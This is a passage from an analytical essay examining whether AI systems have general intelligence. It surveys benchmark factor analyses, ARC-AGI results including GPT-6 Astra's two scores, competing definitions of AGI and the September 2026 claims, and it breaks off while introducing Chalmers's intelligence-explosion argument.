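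Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample and found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues used principal components to predict how models would do on new tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied their method to another set of tasks and found that the first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variance.

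Two other analyses also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses Epoch AI's own collection of results.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
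|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, three factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, one general factor and a smaller one | 66% for the general factor |
| Kearns | Models on a public leaderboard | 19 | Factor analysis, five factors | 72% of the shared variance for the largest |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal components | About 50% for the first |
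| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% for the first |

Burnell's three factors and Ilić's one differ less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the variance among several correlated factors instead of giving as much as possible to the first. Their 27 tests had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the arithmetic above a first principal component would have accounted for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%, of the variance. The same scores can therefore be described using one large component or three overlapping abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* instead treats the contrast as a sign that researchers have not yet tested a wide enough range of abilities.

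Researchers also check whether the smaller components explain more variance than they would in random data. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components pass this check. The general factor is clearly large, but whether the smaller components are real depends on the data set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

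Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a single score for each model. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark. If other models were tested on both, their results show how much harder the second benchmark is, and Epoch can use this to place the old and new models on one scale. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve gives a model's expected score at each level of the index.

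The index assumes that there is one scale, so it can't prove that there is one. The benchmarks could still have fitted that scale badly, but on the whole they fit it well. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks that go into it, although the lowest is 0.46. Separately, it found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's coding score therefore predicts its mathematics score nearly as well as a second mathematics test would, which is hard to explain if each ability depends on a separate mechanism.

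The units of the index are less meaningful than the ranking, because the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100.

### Ability, scale or the choice of tests

A general factor can appear just because a sample covers a wide range of ages or release dates. If researchers tested everyone from toddlers to adults, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. Similarly, a model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks will correlate. Epoch AI warns that this inflates its correlations. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from his data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the factor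 but far from all of it.

Kearns suspects that the general factor is largely a proxy for a model's size (its number of parameters). When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between people's test scores. When he then included size in a statistical model, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor accounting for 72%.

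The factor split because he had also changed the scale of the scores, not because he had controlled for size, so the result is not strong evidence for his suspicion. On the new scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counted for far more than a rise from 50% to 51%. When he changed the scale without controlling for size, he got almost the same result, with factors of 41% and 37%. The number of abilities a researcher finds can therefore depend on a technical decision about how to score the tests.

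If making a model larger improves its coding, mathematics and reading together, size is a cause of general ability, not a rival explanation for the results. The amount of neural tissue may play the same role in people. A bigger problem is that nearly all these studies compare language models with one another. Developers build these models in similar ways, so the general factor may not hold across different kinds of machine. Suppose researchers tested a chess program, a translation program and a self-driving car at all three jobs, and each scored 100 at its own job and 0 at the others. Every pair of tests would have a correlation of −0.5, and there would be no general factor.

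A general factor in a group of machines doesn't show that any of them is good at everything. Test scores in a class of six-year-olds have a general factor, although none of the children can do algebra. Gignac and a colleague have proposed that "AGI" should refer to the pattern of correlations instead of a level of ability. On that definition, a group of models could have AGI even if they all performed poorly, but nobody in the dispute between Pinker and Aaronson uses the term that way.

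Epoch AI describes two possible causes of the general factor in language models. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. This second explanation is similar to Pinker's car rating, with rich companies in place of expensive cars. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

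Epoch's own data contain a small hint of the contingent world. After the general component, the next largest combines good results on computer-use tasks with poor results on vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But this "Claudiness" is only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch considers it weak evidence.

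Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up. Among models from the year to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance, but among models from the following six months it accounted for only 77%. But each figure comes from just seven models, and no second factor was larger than chance would produce. The fall may also have occurred because the tests became too easy. Once most models get nearly full marks on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which weakens correlations.

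Krakauer also reports that when he removes the general component, the remaining scores tend to correlate negatively, and he concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But much of the negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing that component. Each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above average on one test has to be below average on others. With five tests, that alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The pairs of tests that still correlate positively, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are better evidence of separate abilities, though the data cover only 19 models.

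### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more basic objection to the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all minds on one scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs such a scale on its vertical axis. Like Pinker, they define intelligence in terms of goals and environments, and they call it more general the more of these it covers. There are a vast number of both and no uniquely correct way to weight them, so any single score is arbitrary.

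They also doubt that the abilities belong together. Finding an object in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, but it is not obviously the same thing as solving verbal puzzles. But leaving vision out of intelligence would exclude much of what brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. The same goes for grasping objects and understanding speech. They argue that even accumulated knowledge and the ability to solve new problems are too different to compare on one scale.

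Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the linear model with a distinction between "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. A mind is familiar to the extent that it behaves like ours or works like ours inside. An octopus is stranger than a dog, but it still has to find food and a mate. AI is stranger than either, because it has a different structure and history and its makers choose its goals. They therefore expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

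Researchers can make a program misidentify what is in a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Critics such as Gary Marcus have taken these failures as evidence that the programs' understanding is superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the failures with optical illusions, which fool nearly everybody but don't show that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see.

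They conclude that failing bizarrely at one or a few tasks does not disprove general intelligence. If intelligence is a single scale, one mistake that no child would make could place a machine below every child, but if abilities are separate, the mistake shows only a weakness in one ability. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has a person's other abilities. This argument is fair, but enough failures must count against general intelligence, or the claim that a machine has it would be empty. Their definition meets this requirement, because a machine that failed at a broad range of tasks would not have general intelligence.

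Their philosophical case against a single scale is stronger than their empirical one. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human abilities correlate poorly, but people's scores on different tests have an average correlation of nearly 0.5, and Epoch's benchmarks have a median correlation of about 0.7. They could rightly reply that benchmarks cover a small part of what minds do. But a score can be useful even if its weights are arbitrary, because when abilities correlate strongly, most sensible sets of weights give nearly the same ranking.

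They also predict that people will keep outdoing machines at some things as long as the two have different structures. Different structures make different strengths and weaknesses likely, but they don't rule out Alexander's suggestion that even a machine's weakest abilities could pass the human level.

### How uneven the models are

To measure strange failures, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, gave them to ten models, and compared the models' results with those of small groups of people.

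In one test, the player fills in the missing piece of a grid of patterns. People got 81% right with pictures, but only about 44% on similar puzzles written in symbols. The models did better with text than with pictures. In another test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen a box without reason. People found it hard to remember where they had looked, but scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, but some scored close to zero on the harder version when they had to read the boxes from an image. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when it also received a written description that added no information.

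The results were also unstable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical attempts. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse in the same conditions as people did. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released better ones, which may not have these weaknesses. Still, the results show that a model could have a high general score and fail at something most people find easy.

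### What evidence would decide it

The most useful test would be to see whether a model's general score predicts its performance on new kinds of tasks. If intelligence is one quantity, the score should predict performance well even on tasks that are nothing like those used to calculate it, whereas if there are many separate abilities, the prediction should fail once the tasks are unfamiliar enough.

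Kearns ran a limited version of this test. He left out each of 19 tasks in turn, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lower scores on the omitted task to predict the top fifth of scores. His method had an average squared error of 1.16 and Ruan's had 1.47, a difference that could easily be chance. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56. A model's performance on other tasks predicted its score much better than its size did. But both of the better methods used five dimensions, not one, and all 19 tasks came from the same collection.

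Results from the three psychological tests are mixed. The models' average score on them correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so a general score would have predicted most of the variation. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmarks, so a general score would have predicted almost none of their variation. With at most ten models, chance could have produced that low figure even if the true correlation were moderate.

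Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and that developers have not trained their models on. It notes that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. It also notes that well-known benchmarks may not be typical, because benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. A fair test would need many new tasks, chosen before anyone has seen results and then kept secret. It should also compare models of similar age and size, since otherwise the general score might succeed only because it separates old models from new ones.

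Spearman's single quantity and Thomson's overlapping abilities can produce the same correlations, so prediction alone would not distinguish them. Researchers would need an experiment. They could train a model intensively on one skill, such as programming, and measure the effect on its other skills. If nearly all of them, including those that seem unrelated to programming, improved by the amount that the general factor predicts, that would favour one underlying ability. If only skills with an obvious connection to programming improved, that would favour Thomson's picture, and if no other skill improved, it would favour Pinker's.

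Companies already have a large stake in the answer. Epoch AI notes that developers are spending heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which makes most sense if models don't pick up those skills from their other training. Even then, Epoch sees no limit in principle to what developers could add, so a machine could still become general without one underlying ability, though developers would have to pay for each improvement separately.

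## Whether the standard for AGI moves when machines meet it

Developers often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for people's habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Some critics reply that developers change the test too, by making it easier. If the standard keeps moving, AGI is not a fixed idea, and nobody can say how close a machine has come to it. A fair way to check whether it has moved is to look at what people expected each test to show before any machine passed it.

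### Chess and conversation

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program that could beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with the game and prefer to talk about poetry.

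Chess had been a proxy for thinking, but it suddenly mattered less after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article reports Hofstadter's explanation that people protect humanity's special status by downgrading any skill that a machine acquires. His own forecast suggests a more innocent explanation. People expected a chess champion to need general intelligence because human champions have it, and Deep Blue proved them wrong. Keeping chess as the test would have meant calling Deep Blue generally intelligent, even though it could not hold a conversation.

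Turing's test was harder to dismiss, because the judge can ask about anything. In 1950 he proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. For decades people considered the test nearly impossible to pass and thought success would be a strong sign of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*

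But some very simple programs did well at the Turing test. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, recounts that Eliza, a 1960s chatbot with stock replies such as "Tell me more", convinced some people that it understood them. Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, passed a Turing test competition in 2014. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reports that in March 2025 judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The judges were therefore right only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. According to Scientific American, the achievement barely made the news.

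That indifference looks more like the AI effect than the reaction to Deep Blue does, because GPT-4.5 could do much besides pass the test. But after Eliza and Goostman, people already had reason to distrust short conversations with ordinary judges. Metaculus's forecasting question uses a two-hour test with expert questioners, which keeps Turing's idea and removes much of that weakness.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

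Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to reward quick learning rather than knowledge. The solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a hidden rule changes them, then must apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a program able to solve these puzzles as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, has since released two harder versions.

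| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing (an early version of o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 54% (a system built on Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

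Some researchers saw o3's score on the first version of ARC as a breakthrough towards AGI, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Others disagreed, including the computer scientist Ben Recht, who said, "There’s nothing about ARC that’s general." A program with enough computing power could also generate every possible answer and pick the one that fitted best. o3 cost about $30 per puzzle in its efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in another.

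Results on ARC-AGI-2 supported the doubters. The average person solves 60% of its puzzles, but the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which used much less computing than the record-setting version, solved about 3%. So a high score on the first version had not shown what Chollet expected it to. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by itself, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers had reached 54% (ARC Prize, 2025).

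Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Until then, he can make new tests without changing this criterion. He put it in those words only after o3 had done well on the first version of his test, but before the other two came out.

The rule is very strict, however. A machine that failed at one kind of puzzle that people find easy would not count as an AGI, even if it beat people at everything else.

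ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public with no special experience of puzzles and found that people could solve every game. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, but it expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the machines could solve.

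### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved that expectation six months later. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This comparison leaves out people who got stuck.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next, and it scored 62.7%. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. In that set-up Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

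Memory made more difference than thinking time. With its reasoning effort turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up, far above its best score in the standard one. The human players could remember what they had just been thinking, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because they all get the same set-up. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up as well. This is a strange requirement, because nobody would test a person by erasing their thoughts after every move.

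Neither score shows how Astra would do outside such games. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and concludes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." This is consistent with what ARC Prize said in March, before any model had reached 1%.

### Definitions with a pass mark

Other researchers have tried to write the standard down in full. In 2023, Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a general system "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. The two higher grades are "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". The researchers put the best language models of the time at "Emerging" and thought that "Competent" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, as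 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weighted equally, using tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give people.

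| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. A system that was perfect at everything else but couldn't form lasting memories would score 90% and fail. That seems reasonable, because an employee who forgot every day's work overnight would soon lose the job. But a score of 100% may require more than the definition does. The sample questions include the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults couldn't answer both.

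Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which Legg co-wrote, also lists ten abilities, including attention and "metacognition", a system's knowledge of its own thinking. According to Kahn, an AGI would have to match the median adult with at least a secondary education on all ten.

Requiring at least a median score on all ten abilities is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose people's scores on each ability follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 with their scores on every other, which is about the usual correlation between mental tests. Then only one person in eleven would reach the median on all ten, so most people wouldn't have general intelligence by this standard. But the comparison group is arguably easier to match than the skilled adults of 2023, so Google DeepMind has raised one part of its standard and lowered another.

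Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, defined AGI in May 2023 as intelligence that is flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human ...". Marcus writes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that Goertzel and Legg both approved this definition. "Comparable" is vague, but he has proposed specific tests, such as following the plot of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Later he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

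### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think that machines had already passed any reasonable test before Astra appeared. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the best-known case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view, close to Pinker's and LeCun's, that nobody has it.

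We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge their intelligence by what they do. The commentary judges machines the same way, using what Johnson describes, in the university's account, as a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence.

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it can win gold medals at academic olympiads, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about practical and creative matters.
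- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models meet the first two standards. Hardly any human meets the last, so a machine's failure to meet it can't show that the machine lacks general intelligence. They also accuse sceptics of always predicting failure just beyond whatever machines have achieved. In a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they complain that such a theory can survive any evidence and call it "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

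The argument exposes a real double standard. Nobody thinks a person lacks general intelligence because she makes silly mistakes or hasn't won a Nobel Prize. But the same achievement may be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. If a teenager wins a medal at the mathematical olympiad, we can be confident that she can also remember last week and learn a new job. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. So an examiner has to test a machine directly for many abilities that we can take for granted in a person.

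The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the method altogether. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he separates what intelligence is from how we could detect it, and says the commentary must answer the first question before it can answer the second. In a passage that Briggs quotes in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, he adds that the Turing test "cannot distinguish genuine intelligence from a mere clever simulation".

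Feser can't be accused of changing the standard, because no performance would satisfy him. A machine could run a hospital and he could still call it a simulation. His objection matters if the question is whether machines understand anything, but much less if AGI means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, since a simulated doctor that always gave the right diagnosis would replace real doctors.

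Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply differently in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks. Models may learn to pass a test by training on similar questions, then fail when conditions change slightly. The paper also describes an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Models and people often agreed on the ratings but used different criteria, and the models gave confident answers where people withheld judgement.

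Their point about reliability is good, and more testing could settle it. Their objection to judging intelligence by behaviour at all is less convincing. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of AGI, but Legg and Hutter's score depends only on how much reward an agent earns. A system that earned the same reward by unfamiliar means would get the same score.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further than Chen and colleagues and dates AGI to the first large language models. He argues that generality is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the early language models were poor at most things but could attempt almost anything. He and Peter Norvig announced AGI's arrival on those grounds in 2023. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts this with the view of Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, that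 a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet. Agüera y Arcas's position is consistent and fits the original contrast with narrow AI, but it makes AGI a much smaller achievement than the one investors are paying for and critics fear.

### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's launch page makes no such claim, as Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, points out. Brockman also conceded in an interview that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined had not come, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*

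Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of AI runs on, was blunter. On 6 September he wrote, "AGI has arrived," without defining it. He had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed as a test whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang said it could already, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. Kahn reports that later in the same conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In August, according to TechSpot, he had called AGI a senseless milestone.

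Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in remarks quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance, and that he felt vindicated because it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long recommended. He thinks it still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that there wasn't enough evidence yet, The Next Web (2026) reported.

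In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed since 1950. It separated Astra's results from those of other OpenAI models, including a more capable one that produced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI made both models, but that is no reason to credit Astra with the proof. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet establish that Astra was an AGI. It found no comparable test for some abilities, which doesn't show that Astra would fail one.

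The research firm Forrester reached the opposite verdict, using criteria it wrote down in August 2025. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Astra can learn within a session, collaborate a little and build its own tools. But Forrester's "competent AGI" only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", so it needn't be general. Forrester also attributes the tool-building to the run that scored 62.7%, but ARC Prize saw Astra write software libraries for the games in a different set-up, where it could run code.

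The table applies ten definitions to Astra. "Not shown" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Definition of AGI | Date | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud: can replace people in essentially any industrial or military work | 1997 | The published tests cover work at a computer | Not shown |
| Goertzel: controls itself, solves varied problems and learns to solve new ones | 2006 | Learns unfamiliar games, but keeps nothing after the session | Arguably met |
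| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 2018 | 59.3% on a test of office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step workflows | Not shown |
| "Levels of AGI": matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | 2023 | No comparison with skilled adults across enough tasks | "Emerging" met, "Competent" not shown |
| Marcus: as flexible, resourceful and reliable as people | 2023 | Clear gains in programming | Not met, in Marcus's view |
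| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can attempt almost any task posed in words | 2023 | Earlier models could already do this | Met |
| Forrester: learns, collaborates and builds tools | 2025 | Learns for one session and collaborates unreliably | Barely met, in Forrester's view |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities | 2025 | No published score, and no lasting memory of what it learns | Probably not met |
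| Chen and colleagues: converses adequately and performs at expert level | 2026 | Earlier models had already done enough | Met |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*: matches the median adult on ten abilities | 2026 | Good tests don't yet exist for five of the ten | Not shown |

All ten definitions are older than Astra, so nobody wrote one to include or exclude it. But two of the definitions it meets, one by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig and the other by Chen and colleagues, come from arguments that existing models already qualified as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also knew what GPT-4 and GPT-5 could do when they chose their ten abilities. In August 2026, their project page still listed scores for only those two models.

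### Who moved the standard

If sceptics raise the standard for AGI whenever a machine meets it, the same people should give different criteria before and after. Forrester accuses Marcus of this. It says he helped define AGI as the level of a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

The complaint is partly right. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The list has only seven other tasks, so a system would need to do at least one of these three to reach eight, and very few well-educated adults could manage that. But Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024, before Hendrycks's definition and long before Astra. He has two standards, one higher than the other, and he published both in advance.

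Goertzel is a better example of a retreat. His definition, which Kahn quotes, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including new ones. Astra arguably meets it. After using Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. But his definition doesn't require a creative spark, and a machine can be as intelligent as a person without doing anything Goertzel can't.

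In other cases people were right to replace a test, because a machine had passed it without having the ability it was supposed to reveal. Deep Blue did this with chess, and Goostman with short conversations. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the average person on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. o3's failure on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence of the same kind, because OpenAI had changed the model after its success on ARC-AGI-1. Nobody has yet found a comparable failure for Astra. ARC Prize has good reasons to doubt that success at closed games will carry over to the world, but it would need to show Astra failing at similar, open-ended problems to make its case as strong as the one against chess as a test.

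Experts disagree even about a single model on a single day, which neither sceptics' pride nor bad tests can explain. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said that AGI might never happen and another said that it already had. They were probably judging by different standards, as people have since the 1990s. Each written definition stays the same, but the meaning of "AGI" changes when somebody switches definitions without saying so.

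Developers and their allies have often lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus lists four ways of doing this: defining AGI by economic value, defining it by profit, fitting the definition to existing models, and giving no definition at all. He jokes that the iPhone met the profit definition long ago. His complaint about economic value is partly mistaken, because he treats the definition in OpenAI's charter as a retreat from what people were saying in 2023, but the charter dates from 2018. He rightly notes, though, that a company could satisfy the charter's definition with a separate specialised system for each job. Pinker could accept that such a collection of gadgets was possible without changing his mind about general intelligence.

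The largest reduction in the standard, the removal of physical skills, has attracted less attention. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Science News reports that as robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed AGI to what a person can do at a computer. Critics accepted the change too. The ten tasks in Marcus's bet do not include his kitchen test, and he, Hendrycks and their co-authors left out physical skills because they wanted to measure mental ability.

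## Whether an intelligence explosion is a well-defined event

An examiner can in principle test whether a machine meets a definition of AGI, but an intelligence explosion is a change in the pace of progress, so testing for one requires a record of progress over time and a unit to measure it in. Public announcements rarely include either. In July 2026, Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the executives announcing the singularity, including Altman and Elon Musk, had not defined it. He tried several definitions himself, such as technology that grows beyond human control and a future nobody can foresee, and concluded that none had been met.

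Even careful writers change what they mean by "intelligence explosion". Also in July, the economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that little had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion". In November, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he used the phrase for AI that becomes godlike almost instantly, and described a debate about whether that would ever happen.

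### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when particular inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens once such minds exist |
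| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until machines are far beyond people |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's curve for computing power to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. They also assume that the curve won't steepen once machines do the research, but the explosion school says it will.

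On the strong claim, an intelligence explosion works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, a hundred improvements lead to 900 more in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the process keeps growing until it reaches some limit.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Besides Yudkowsky's three, they include the arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of social organisation, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which hardly anyone thinks plausible. Another is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. By that definition, the singularity may already have happened in some fields. Sandberg cites one estimate that puts the midpoint of progress in physics at 1925.

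### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The intelligence explosion is the version of the singularity with the clearest mechanism, and the philosopher David Chalmers set it out as an explicit argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

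1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

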